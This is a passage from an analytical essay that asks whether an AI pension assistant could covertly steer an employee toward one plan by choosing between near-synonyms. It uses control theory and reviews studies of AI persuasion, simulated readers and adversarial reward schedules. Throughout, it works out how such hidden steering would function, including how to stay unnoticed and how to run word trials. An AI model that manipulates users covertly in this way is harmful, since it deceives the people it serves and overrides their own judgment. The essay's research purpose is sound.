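Suppose each push is capped at 0.1 points, but the assistant can observe her leaning perfectly and without delay. The best it can do is push the full 0.1 points toward the target at every step. Process noise adds 1 to the average squared distance per step, while a push of 0.1 removes about 0.2 times the distance. The two balance when the average distance is 5 points. If we treat time as continuous, the distances follow an exponential distribution on each side of the target, so the spread of her leaning around the target is √2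 times the average distance, or about 7 points. With perfect observation and no cap, the spread would be 1 point.

Feedback can make up for not knowing the reader's state, but not for having too little influence over it. The capped assistant always has an accurate reading of the employee's state and can push her in the right direction, but not hard enough to undo a run of bad luck before the next one begins.

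With both the cap and the very noisy signal, the spread is just under 8 points. Replacing that signal with a perfect one would reduce the spread by less than 1 point, while keeping it and doubling the cap to 0.2 would bring the spread below 5. The assistant would therefore gain more from slightly stronger words than from knowing exactly how the employee is responding. This matters for the noise objection, which usually focuses on how hard people are to read.

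Even feeble pushes achieve something. A spread of 7 points that stays at 7 is better than one that grows forever, although the assistant needs hundreds of steps before the difference becomes large. And the result depends heavily on the numbers. For process noise σ per step and a cap of a, the spread is

σ² / (√2 × a).

Halving the push doubles the spread, and halving the noise cuts it to a quarter. In the earlier illustrations, other causes shifted the employee's leaning by 2 points a day and one choice of words shifted it by 1 point. With one such push a day, the formula gives a spread of about 3 points, which is close control on a 100-point scale. So the cap doesn't prove in general that wording is too weak. To find out whether it is, one would have to measure how far a single push moves a person compared with how far she drifts before the next one. The experiments on wording don't provide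 that ratio. The calculation also assumes that the tenth "steady" adds as much as the first, which depends on how repetition changes the word's effect.

The pension assistant differs from this model in one respect. Its aim is to move the employee as far toward Plan A as possible, not to hold her at a particular leaning. If its pushes are small and always work in the same direction, the best choice is the full push toward Plan A every time, whatever she replies, and a series of weekly emails with fixed wording could do the same. In that case feedback doesn't make the steering stronger. It only helps the assistant choose its push, by showing whether "steady" draws this employee toward Plan A or puts her off, or that she has already made up her mind and the assistant can stop. The thermostat comparison therefore slightly overstates the value of her replies, because a thermostat has to switch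 off when the room is warm enough, while the assistant rarely has a reason to push toward Plan B.

### How much one observation is worth

The model's results are for one set of assumptions. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how much a controller can gain by observing a system before acting, which applies to any system and any control rule.

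They measure uncertainty by *entropy*. If a system can be in several states, and state x has probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. An employee who is equally likely to favour either plan has an entropy of 1 bit. If she favours Plan A with a probability of 90 per cent, her entropy is about 0.47 bits, and if she is certain to favour it, her entropy is zero. *Mutual information*, written I(X;C), is the average amount by which knowing the controller's state C reduces the uncertainty about the system's state X. It is zero for an open-loop controller, because its actions have nothing to do with the state of the system.

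The bound is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the reduction in entropy that a closed-loop controller achieves. The first term on the right is the largest reduction that any open-loop action could achieve. Touchette and Lloyd's fuller paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, takes this maximum over every possible starting distribution. Each bit of information the controller gathers therefore lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could have removed without feedback.

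The first term matters because some blind actions are very effective. If the employer enrolled everyone in Plan A automatically, everyone's choice would be certain, and the employer would have needed no information about anyone. Observation becomes valuable when the available actions can't force everyone into the same choice, and synonyms clearly can't.

Suppose the employee is equally likely to favour either plan, and her reply is a weak signal that correctly indicates her leaning 60 per cent of the time. The assistant can either leave her leaning alone or reverse it. No synonym could reverse a leaning, but this assumption separates the value of the information from the assistant's lack of power to act on it. Without the reply, both actions leave her at 50:50. With it, the assistant can reverse her leaning whenever the reply indicates Plan B, so she ends up favouring Plan A 60 per cent of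 the time. The entropy of her leaning falls from 1 bit to 0.971. This reduction of 0.029 bits equals the mutual information between her original leaning and the reply, so the assistant has reached the bound.

Just 0.029 bits of information raised the probability of Plan A by 10 percentage points. To raise the probability that she chooses Plan A to 99 per cent, the assistant would need at least 0.92 bits, more than thirty times as much. Weak signals can therefore shift the odds while falling far short of making one person's choice reliable.

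Touchette and Lloyd also work out a case that fits the 100-point scale. Suppose the employee's distance from the target and the measurement error follow bell curves with variances P and N. A reading from one reply then carries ½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits. With a spread of 5 points and measurement noise of 10, that is ½ log₂(1.25), or 0.16 bits. If the assistant corrects by the full amount of the reading, the spread doubles to 10 points, because only the measurement error remains. If it corrects by the fraction P/(P + N), here one fifth, the spread falls to about 4.5 points, and Touchette and Lloyd show that no other rule could extract more from the same reading.

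This limit applies to one action. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the bound for a single closed-loop actuation and treats repeated ones separately, and *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) likewise describes it as a bound on what one step can achieve. The fact that replies carry only a fraction of a bit therefore does not imply that long-term steering must fail. Touchette and Lloyd extend the analysis to a sequence of actions by counting, at each step, only information the controller didn't already have. In the simplest model, each reading supplies about 0.07 bits of new information, and process noise adds the same amount of uncertainty before the next reading. This is enough information to keep the spread at 3.2 points indefinitely, provided the pushes are strong enough to use it.

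The same accounting clarifies the pinball dispute. Touchette and Lloyd show that if errors in a chaotic system grow by some factor at each step, then to hold the system within a given interval, a controller has to measure it that many times more finely than the interval. For Heninger's disks the factor is 5, so a player who could nudge the ball between bounces, and wanted to keep it within 1 cm of a chosen path, would have to measure its position to within 2 mm each time. A forecaster who wants to know the ball's position after 12 bounces needs atomic precision at the start. The player needs log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per bounce, which comes to 28 bits over 12 bounces, and the forecaster needs the same 28 bits at the launch. Feedback spreads the required information over time without reducing the total, so no single measurement has to be extraordinarily precise.

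Touchette and Lloyd tested their limit in simulations of the logistic map, a standard chaotic system in which each value x between 0 and 1 is followed by rx(1 − x). When r is 3.7825, the values jump erratically. The controller made small changes to r whenever x fell in a narrow band around the target of 0.7355. It was switched on at step 50 and held the system near the target for 100 steps, but the erratic jumps returned as soon as it was switched off. When the sensor was subject to random noise, the system strayed noticeably further from the target than the theoretical minimum, because the control rule did not make full use of the sensor's information.

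Small pushes were enough here because the controller waited until the system came close to the target by itself. An assistant might similarly save its effort for moments when the employee is nearly balanced between the plans, but it would have to recognise those moments from her replies. Touchette and Lloyd also had equations for predicting the effect of each change in r, and no such equations exist for people. The jumps returned after step 150. Similarly, if the employee's leaning were chaotic, the assistant would lose control of it soon after the conversation ended, possibly before she signed the form.

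The bound doesn't account for which outcome people reach or whether the assistant's words can influence them. Entropy measures only how uncertain an outcome is, so a controller that reliably drove everyone to Plan B would score as well as one that drove them to Plan A. The bound is also only an upper limit. An assistant that knew exactly what the employee thought still couldn't steer her if its words had no effect on her.

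### Readers are controllers too

Real readers return to habits, consult others and resist pressure, whereas the employee in the simplest model is moved only by noise and pushes. Touchette and Lloyd describe one goal of a controller as protecting a system from the effects of its environment, and people do something like this for their own opinions. For the employee, the assistant's wording is one more disturbance, and she may correct for it as the assistant corrects for her colleague's boasting.

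Suppose habit makes the employee close 10 per cent of the gap between her current leaning and her settled view at each step. If nobody steers her, her spread around the settled view stays at about 2.3 points, since 1/√(1 − 0.9²) is 2.3. This undermines the fourth premise of the noise objection, but habit also reduces the effect of the assistant's pushes. If the assistant pushes her toward Plan A by 0.1 points at every step, she moves until her own correction equals the push, which happens 1 point from her settled view, and she goes no further however long the assistant continues. To hold her 10 points away, the assistant would have to push her by 1 point at every step, ten times the cap. Once it stops pushing, about half of the shift disappears within seven steps.

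Better observation wouldn't change any of these figures, because the assistant would only see her return to her old view in more detail. A lasting change in her settled view could change them, for instance if she came to think of herself as a cautious investor, but the model doesn't cover whether choices between near-synonyms can cause such a change.

Even so, a shift of 1 point matters if her settled view is exactly balanced, because it raises the probability that she favours Plan A at a given moment from 50 to 67 per cent. If her settled view is 5 points on Plan B's side, the same shift raises it only from about 1.5 to 4 per cent.

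Consulting others is a second correction, and she can do it without suspecting anything, for example by asking what her sister chose. One conversation with a pensions adviser who shows her what inflation does to a fixed income might move her by 10 points, and at 0.1 points a time the assistant would need 100 pushes in a row to undo it. The adviser can have more influence than the assistant despite being slower, less skilled with words and unaware of her moods, because the adviser can give her reasons while the assistant is limited to choosing synonyms.

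This protection depends on the other people being independent of the assistant. Suppose the employee and her colleagues have no settled views about pensions and just move toward one another's average opinion. If the assistant steers only her, they pull her back. If it steers all of them by 0.1 points a step, the average moves too, and after 100 steps the whole office has shifted by 10 points without anyone's view standing out. Asking a colleague would then reassure her that her new view was normal. So consultation protects people better against a system that steers only one of them than against one that steers everyone the same way.

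Resistance to pressure can do more than cancel a push. A reader who senses that the assistant is selling her Plan A may move toward Plan B, so the assistant's influence works against its aim just when it is pushing hardest. But she can only resist a push she notices, and one near-synonym in an even-handed paragraph gives her very little to notice. Even a warning in advance did not protect participants in the autocomplete experiments. The reader's habits and her sister's advice will pull her back even if she never suspects the assistant, but she will deliberately resist only once its purpose has started to show.

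## What a reader's replies reveal

In the simplest model of steering, the assistant receives a reading of the employee's leaning at every step, with a typical error of 10 points. Real employees instead write "thanks, that helps", ask about fees or stop writing. The first premise of the closed-loop reply is that such messages carry information about the reader state. They must carry some, but for the closed-loop reply to succeed, the information also has to be good enough to act on, and a system that acts on it has to persuade people better than one that sends everybody the same text.

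### What a reply can hide

Politeness is the most obvious problem. Suppose the employee responds warmly to a description of Plan A 80 per cent of the time if she favours that plan, and 60 per cent of the time if she favours Plan B. If both preferences were equally likely beforehand, a warm reply raises the probability that she favours Plan A from 50 to only 57 per cent, while a cool reply lowers it to 33 per cent. A cool reply is therefore more informative, but polite people rarely give one. By Touchette and Lloyd's measure, her reply carries on average less than 0.04 bits of information about which plan she favours.

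A reader's politeness distorts the result less when the assistant is only comparing how well two words work. If she always seems 5 points keener on Plan A than she is, the error is the same after "steady" as after "flat", so it cancels when the assistant compares the two replies. It doesn't cancel if her politeness varies, for instance if she is more polite when she disagrees.

People also say they agree when they don't. A reader might write "that makes sense" just to end the conversation. If she writes "Yes, the income is steady," she accepts a fact about Plan A but may still prefer Plan B. She might also raise objections to Plan A because she is seriously considering it.

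Silence is even harder to interpret than a reply, since the reader may have made up her mind, lost interest or stepped away. It can also distort what a system learns from many users. If a word annoys some readers so much that they leave, the replies from those who stay will make the word look better than it is.

The number of replies may limit the assistant most. Suppose the employee's replies are 1 point more favourable, on average, after "steady" than after "flat", and each reply has a typical error of 10 points. If she sends six replies, the assistant can try each word three times. The difference between the two averages has a typical error of about 8 points, so the assistant identifies the better word only about 55 per cent of the time. To be right 84 per cent of the time, it would need about 200 replies to each word.

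Six replies is about what paid participants send in studies of AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 7 turns and 9 minutes per political conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 6 turns and 14 minutes, counting a message and its answer as one turn. Both teams question whether people would keep up such conversations outside a paid survey, so an employee with a quick question about her pension might well send fewer replies.

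The assistant can remedy this simply by asking her which plan she is leaning towards. Someone who wants help with a choice is unlikely to find the question odd, and the assistant would learn more from an honest answer than from the tone of six polite replies.

### Belief ratings after every message

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked that kind of question repeatedly. Each participant rated their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100, then discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-5 and rated it again after each of the model's messages. The model argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or below and against it otherwise. It could lie, but each message was limited to 300 characters.

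The analyses cover 255 participants, who each completed one round. Some discussed standard debating topics, some talked aloud instead of typing, and 106 discussed a decision in their own lives, such as whether to leave a job. Most conversations about standard topics lasted exactly four turns. In all three settings, beliefs moved further in the AI's direction than in a control group that chatted about something unrelated, although the control group had only nine people.

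The researchers tracked how beliefs changed during a conversation in 84 people who discussed the claim "Social media are making people stupid". An algorithm sorted their ratings into two clusters. The 44 people in the first barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position on average, while the 40 in the second ended about 44 points closer. The second group moved mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back before settling.

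This doesn't show that there are two kinds of reader. The researchers set the algorithm to find two clusters, and it would have found two even if people varied smoothly from stubborn to persuadable. Moore and colleagues say the clusters mostly reflect how far people moved overall. Some of that movement may not be persuasion. The AI always argued for the other side of the scale, so anyone who gave a less extreme rating the second time counted as partly persuaded.

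Even so, the ratings would be useful to a closed-loop system. An early rating would probably separate many of the people who were moving from those who weren't, and later ratings would show the drift back, which a system that stopped after its first success would miss. But knowing that someone isn't moving doesn't help much unless the system has something better to try. About half of these people barely moved even though the persuader could invent facts and change its arguments after every reply, whereas the pension assistant could only change its adjectives.

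A covert system would also have to infer most of these ratings. The study measured belief with a direct question, so it doesn't show how accurately a system could estimate a rating from the text of a reply. The pension assistant could ask the employee once without arousing suspicion, but not after every message. Moore and colleagues also note that repeated questions can encourage people to keep their ratings stable.

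Replies are also hard to learn from because an assistant chooses its words in response to them. In the study, people in the cluster that moved had received more emotional messages. Those messages may have persuaded them, but GPT-5 wrote each message after reading what the person had said, so it may have become more emotional with people who were already changing their minds. An assistant that studied its own past conversations would face the same ambiguity. To find out whether "steady" works, it would sometimes have to choose its words at random, which means sometimes using a word it expects to be worse.

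### Does adapting to the reader add anything?

If replies are useful, a system that reads them should persuade people better than one that doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues made a similar comparison in a 2025 study of nearly 77,000 British adults, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues across three experiments. Most people in the treatment groups talked with a model, but some instead read a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. The messages moved opinions by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations moved them 2.9 points further than the messages did with GPT-4o, and 3.6 points further with GPT-4.5.

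A conversation can adapt to the reader, but it also contains more text and more claims, and it makes people put their own views into words. Any of these could account for the extra 3 points.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear benefit from adapting to the reader. In two preregistered survey experiments, they compared a generic message from a language model with customised messages and with interactive exchanges meant to make people think harder about the issue. All were about equally persuasive. According to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026), the team used a language model as the persuader because, unlike human persuaders, it could keep tone and style consistent across thousands of exchanges.

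Hackenburg and colleagues say their result on conversation contrasts sharply with the results of smaller recent studies. A difference of 3 points is easy to miss without a very large sample, so the two findings may be compatible. If they are, conversation has only a modest advantage.

The 2025 study also tested personalisation by giving some models the participant's initial rating and her explanation of it, and giving others demographic and political details as well. This added 0.43 points on average, and none of the methods added more than 1 point. Models without these details could still read everything the participant wrote during the conversation, so the 0.43 points measure the benefit of knowing more about her in advance, not the benefit of seeing her replies.

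The nearest thing to a closed-loop controller in the study was a *reward model*, a second AI system trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's belief, given the conversation so far. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted change. This made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. The pension assistant's drafts would be even more similar, since they could differ only in their near-synonyms.

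The reward model had access to each person's replies when it selected responses, so it could have worked by adapting to that person. It could also have selected responses that would have been more persuasive to anyone. The responses it selected did contain slightly more factual claims, about 1.2 more per conversation. Elsewhere in the study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, the added claims would account for only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. Much of the gain therefore came from something other than the number of claims, possibly adaptation.

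However, the strategies that depend most on listening did badly. The researchers told some models to use deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about the other person's experiences and listens without judging. These models did worse than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The most successful instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Across all conditions in the study, the number of checkable claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

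### Debaters and a slower AI

A later set of experiments made the AI write less but still let it respond to the reader. In their 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss a policy with either an AI system or a human persuader, and compared the change in their opinions with that of a control group that chatted about something non-political.

Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. Although the debaters had helped choose the issues, had prepared for about 8 hours and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000, the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

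Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about 8 hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. In effect, they received the outcome data that a persuader needs, according to the closed-loop reply. Their results improved by only 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. People may learn more slowly from such data than machines do, but the debaters also had only about 20 past conversations each, and the result of a single conversation is very noisy.

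The researchers next limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent about a minute and a half on each, while the AI had been writing 294 words almost instantly. Under these limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters and 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI. Its conversations lasted about as long as before (6.4 turns, compared with 6.5), so it had about as many chances to read a reply and respond. But it gave less information, with checkable claims falling from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

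So the AI's advantage over expert humans came mostly from volume. If it had come from reading people better, the slower AI should have kept more of it. The test is imperfect because someone who writes 50 words can't answer as many of the other person's points as someone who writes 300. People felt somewhat less understood by the slower AI, but that drop was only about half as large as the drop in how much they thought they had learned.

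A rough comparison across the two studies supports the same conclusion. A fixed 200-word message moved people by about 7 points. The slower AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and moved them by nearly 10, and the unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words and moved them by about 14. The issues and models differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but persuasion seems to rise with the amount of text, with each extra word adding less than the one before. The gain between 200 and 350 words looks large for so few extra words, so adaptation may explain part of it.

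Listening didn't help the human persuaders much either. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

The debater study also suggests which signals would mislead an assistant. Conversation length could be one, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the slower AI in shorter conversations (4.7 turns against 6.4). People's own accounts of a conversation are not very precise either. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a non-persuasive chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. People then rated the AI higher on all 14 statements about how it might have persuaded them.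 Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. An assistant would therefore learn little from these ratings about what had persuaded people.

Even an accurate reading of someone's opinion right after a conversation is a weak guide to her opinion later. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If the employee signs her form some weeks after talking to the assistant, her last message may reflect a shift in opinion that has partly faded by then.

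### Simulated readers

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers train persuaders using language models to simulate readers. The gains they report are often much larger than those from experiments on people, but are weaker evidence.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, built the most complete feedback loop of this kind. Each simulated reader had a hidden psychological profile, such as a dislike of being pressured. After each reply from the reader, the researchers made a temporary copy of the conversation and used it to ask the reader three yes-or-no questions, including whether it was more open to the proposal than before. They calculated the reader's belief from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no", and rewarded the persuader whenever that belief rose. They also rewarded the persuader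 based on the final decision.

After this training, simulated readers fully accepted the persuader's proposal in 52.5 per cent of conversations, compared with 35.8 per cent for the best version trained without the belief signal. This is good evidence that frequent, accurate signals can help a persuader learn. But an assistant cannot secretly question a copy of a real person, and the employee's typed replies are a far worse guide to her beliefs.

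The experiment also shows that giving a useful signal too much weight can make a persuader less effective. When Liu and colleagues doubled the weight on the belief signal, the persuader raised the readers' measured belief just as much, but full acceptance fell to 30 per cent. Before any training, the persuader had made simulated readers feel that it understood their worries without making them more open to the proposal. A human reader who feels understood may likewise send warm replies and remain unconvinced.

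Acceptance varied from 45 to 75 per cent depending on which language model played the reader, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work on people. Moore and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would. They compared human participants with ordinary language models playing the same role, and had another language model score how human each record looked. The humans scored 80 out of 100 and the ordinary models about 64. A more elaborate simulator, which tracked several related beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability, scored 81.

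The simulators were nearly equal, however, at predicting people's final beliefs. The elaborate simulator's score of 81 therefore shows that it looked human to another AI, but doesn't establish that it can predict what a given person will think.

The choice of simulator matters most when the simulator is used to train a persuader. Moore and colleagues wrote a deliberately feeble persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false". This moved the ordinary simulated readers further than GPT-5's arguments did. Against five leading language models, the feeble persuader ranked first or second with the ordinary simulators and last with the elaborate one. A persuader trained on an ordinary simulator could therefore learn to repeat a slogan. The researchers didn't try the slogans on people, so their judgement that the elaborate simulator is more realistic here is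 plausible but untested.

Other studies of simulated readers provide less evidence about feedback. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained small models to persuade another language model more effectively. They recruited 45 people, but only to judge whether the simulated reader's changes of mind looked reasonable, and nobody tried to persuade the recruits. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, found that no single persuasive strategy worked everywhere, so they trained models to choose among 11. The models tried to make another language model accept a false fact, such as that a writer had worked in Paris rather than Munich. The training matched strategies to facts but didn't teach the persuader to respond to a listener's replies.

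It is also unclear how much today's chatbots adapt when nobody has trained them to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, simulated 6,000 everyday conversations between five chatbots and users who vented, argued, corrected the chatbot or responded in one of 12 other styles. Without being told to persuade, the chatbots used framing in 34 per cent of their messages and appeals to logic in 69 per cent. Their techniques varied with the topic but hardly at all with the user's style, except that they gave upset users some extra encouragement. This suggests that chatbots adapt little by default. But the researchers recorded only broad techniques, so they would have missed a switch from "volatile" to "variable" after a complaint.

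### Sending one person's messages to another

Researchers can separate the effect of adaptation from the effects of everything else in a conversation by reusing its messages. A system talks with one person and adapts to her replies. The researchers then send the same messages, in the same order, to a second person who started with a similar opinion, so the messages don't respond to what he or she says. If the first person's opinion moves further than the second's, fitting the messages to her replies made the difference.

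None of the experiments by Hackenburg, Argyle or Moore and their colleagues makes this comparison. Moore and colleagues use the word "replay" for a different procedure, in which they gave a simulated reader a real participant's starting beliefs, ran a new conversation and compared the result with the final beliefs of a similar participant. No participant received messages written for someone else.

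In an ordinary conversation, the test could make adaptation look more valuable than it is. A message that begins "You mentioned your mother's pension" makes no sense to a stranger who never mentioned it, and the stranger might be less persuaded because the conversation was incoherent.

Covert lexical steering allows a cleaner version, because the choice between near-synonyms can be varied separately from the content. Suppose the assistant answers each employee's questions normally, but chooses between "steady" and "flat" in one of three ways. For the first group, it chooses in response to the employee's own replies. For the second, it copies the sequence of choices it made for a similar employee in the first group. For the third, it always uses the word that works best on average. Every conversation would be coherent, and the difference between the first two groups would measure the value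 of adapting the words to each employee's replies. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether adapting them works better than always using the best word on average.

The third group matters because a fixed choice could easily work better than adapting to replies. With six replies and a small effect, the assistant would pick the better word for an individual only slightly more often than chance. Suppose "steady" works better for 60 per cent of employees, and "flat" works better for the rest by the same margin. An assistant that always used "steady" would then do better than one that relied on six noisy replies. A sensible system would combine data about people in general with the replies in each conversation, but a short conversation would rarely provide enough evidence to change the choice of word.

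All the human experiments described here tested open persuasion, in which the AI could choose its arguments, add facts and sometimes lie. Many of the largest effects came from supplying more information, which the pension assistant can't do. Adapting only the choice between near-synonyms is therefore likely to gain less than the 3 points that conversations gained over a fixed message, and the gain could be zero.

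Detecting a small gain would take many participants. If employees' opinions after the conversation varied by about 20 points for other reasons, researchers would need roughly 700 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 3 points. For a difference of half a point, they would need about 25,000 in each group. Personalisation added less than half a point in the 2025 experiments, where the AI could choose its arguments as well as its words.

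## How good a model of the reader the system needs

The assistant can infer from a cool reply that the employee is leaning toward Plan B, but not which word would bring her back. To choose that word, it needs a *model* of her, meaning some way to predict how she will respond to "steady" or "flat". It needs some ability to predict her response even if, as the closed-loop reply holds, observation makes accurate prediction unnecessary. A thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater would make a cold room colder, however good its thermometer was.

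### When the correction goes the wrong way

In the simplest model of steering, the assistant corrected by 9.5 per cent of each reading and kept the employee's leaning a typical distance of 3.2 points from the target. That calculation assumed the assistant knew exactly how far its words would move her. If its words had half or twice the expected effect, the typical distance would still be under 4 points. With a fivefold error in either direction, it would be under 6.

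A mistake about direction is far more damaging. If "steady" puts this employee off Plan A, each correction adds 9.5 per cent to the distance instead of removing it, and after 25 steps the distance has grown nearly tenfold. A cap of 0.1 points per push would prevent this exponential growth, but the assistant would still move her 10 points further from the target in 100 steps. Feedback can therefore make up for a poor estimate of a word's strength, but not for a wrong belief about its direction.

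If "steady" attracts 60 per cent of employees and repels the rest, an assistant that uses the word with everyone because it works on average will steer 40 per cent of them away from Plan A. If it also responds to unenthusiastic replies by stressing how steady Plan A is, it will use the word most with the employees it repels.

### Learning the direction by trying

To find out which way a word moves a particular reader, the assistant sometimes has to vary its wording independently of her replies. Suppose it stresses "steady" in proportion to how far she leans toward Plan B, and her lean then shrinks by a tenth at each step. The word may cause all of that change, or she may be returning to her settled view by habit while the word does nothing. It is also possible that habit alone would shrink her lean by a fifth and the word undoes half of that, in which case the assistant is pushing the wrong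 way while appearing to succeed. More data of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because the assistant's rule always pairs the same lean with the same wording. The assistant has to break the rule occasionally, for instance by using a neutral word when the rule calls for "steady".

In the early 1960s the Soviet control engineer Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control*. A controller that doesn't fully understand its system has to steer it while learning how it works, and the most informative action is often not the best one for steering. If the assistant always uses the word it currently thinks is better, it may never discover that it is wrong. Too much experimenting wastes turns on worse words, and the switching may look odd to the reader.

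Experimenting in a short conversation barely improves the choice of word. Suppose 60 per cent of employees respond better to "steady", the effect is 1 point, and the typical error is 10 points per reply. An assistant that tried each word three times and correctly weighed the results against that 60:40 split would choose the right word for about 60.2 per cent of employees, compared with 60 per cent if it always used "steady". It would also have used the word that was probably worse for three turns.

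The assistant could run its trials on other people instead. It would need about 200,000 people to detect a half-point difference in a word's effect between two halves of the workforce, such as employees over and under 50. That is four times as many as it would need to detect a half-point difference in the overall average. A widely used system could reach that many people. But the trials would help only if the people who dislike "steady" share some trait that the system can observe, and the studies of political persuasion found that party, age and gender do little to predict who responds to a message.

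### Choice engineering

The closest experiments on how much a model matters use small payments instead of words. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a task in which a person chooses 100 times between two options. After each choice, she learns whether it earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have. A designer wants her to choose one option, the target, as often as possible. The designer must assign rewards to each option on exactly 25 of the 100 turns, and so controls only their timing. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to arrange the rewards.

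Dan and Loewenstein distinguish two ways to design such a schedule. A choice architect relies on qualitative principles of psychology, such as the strength of first impressions. A choice engineer uses a quantitative model that predicts each choice from earlier choices and rewards.

They compared the two approaches on a simulated learner that followed *Q-learning*, a standard model in which the learner estimates each option's reward from experience and more often chooses the option with the higher estimate. A simple schedule based on first impressions put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's at the end. It led the learner to choose the target on 55 per cent of turns. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64 per cent, and an adaptive one, which set each reward after seeing the learner's previous choices, raised it to 70 per cent. Schedules optimised for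 a different model of human choice did worse than the simple one, with 53 per cent for the fixed version and 52 per cent for the adaptive one.

Feedback therefore added 6 points when the model was right and nothing when it was wrong. This is evidence against the strongest version of the closed-loop reply, that a system watching its target hardly needs a model. The successful designs had an exactly correct model of a single kind of learner, and no model of a person will be that accurate.

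### A network trained on 484 people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tried the adaptive approach on real people. They first trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of past events from one step to the next, on data that Dan and Loewenstein had released. The data recorded the choices of 484 people who had done the task under ordinary schedules. At each turn, the network received the person's last choice and its result, and predicted the next choice. Dezfouli and colleagues found that a small network, with ten units in its recurrent layer, worked best.

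They then trained a second network, the *adversary*, to place the rewards. It practised on the first network rather than on people because it needed hundreds of thousands of practice steps. It earned a point each time the simulated person chose the target.

Finally, 157 new people did the task while the adversary set their rewards. The first network, which had predicted choices to train the adversary, now kept a running summary of each person's real choices. The adversary used that summary to place the next rewards. People chose the target on 70 per cent of turns, compared with 76.4 per cent in simulation, although each option carried 25 rewards.

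In simulated games, the adversary rewarded choices of the target early, until the simulated person was choosing it regularly, and then placed the other option's rewards on turns when she was unlikely to choose that option. It also exploited individual habits. One simulated person tended to try the other option once, get nothing and return to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other option for the next turn, when she probably wouldn't collect it.

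These tactics depended on having the right model. An adversary trained on simulated Q-learners led them to the target on about 73 per cent of turns, but it reached only 58.1 per cent against the network trained on people. The adversary built for people reached only 55.2 per cent against Q-learners. Each adversary lost roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its advantage over chance when its model was wrong. Both of these tests were simulations, so they don't show how real people would respond to an adversary with the wrong model.

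Even the mismatched adversaries moved choices slightly in the intended direction, presumably because almost any learner is drawn to rewards. Readers may not respond as uniformly to the word "steady", so if the pension assistant has the wrong model of a reader, it could push that reader away from the intended choice.

Real people were somewhat harder to steer than simulated ones. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the training data may have differed from those who faced the adversary. More generally, they warn that an adversary may push people into situations that were rare in the training data, where the model predicts poorly. An assistant that had learned from ordinary conversations would face the same risk once it started to steer them.

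The 70 per cent doesn't measure what feedback added, because the study didn't run this task with an open-loop adversary, which gets no information about how a particular person is responding. It used one only in a different task, where people had to press a key for a common shape and hold back for a rare one. By rearranging when the rare shapes appeared, that adversary raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 turns, but a count of errors can't be compared with a share of choices.

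Another task was a ten-round investment game, again with a closed-loop adversary. In each round, people could give the adversary part of a sum of money. The experimenters tripled the amount given, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, it returned a lot at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. When its goal was to even out the two players' earnings, it made those earnings more equal than random repayments did. The method can therefore work for quite different goals, provided that there is a model to practise on.

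### Fixed and adaptive schedules on the same task

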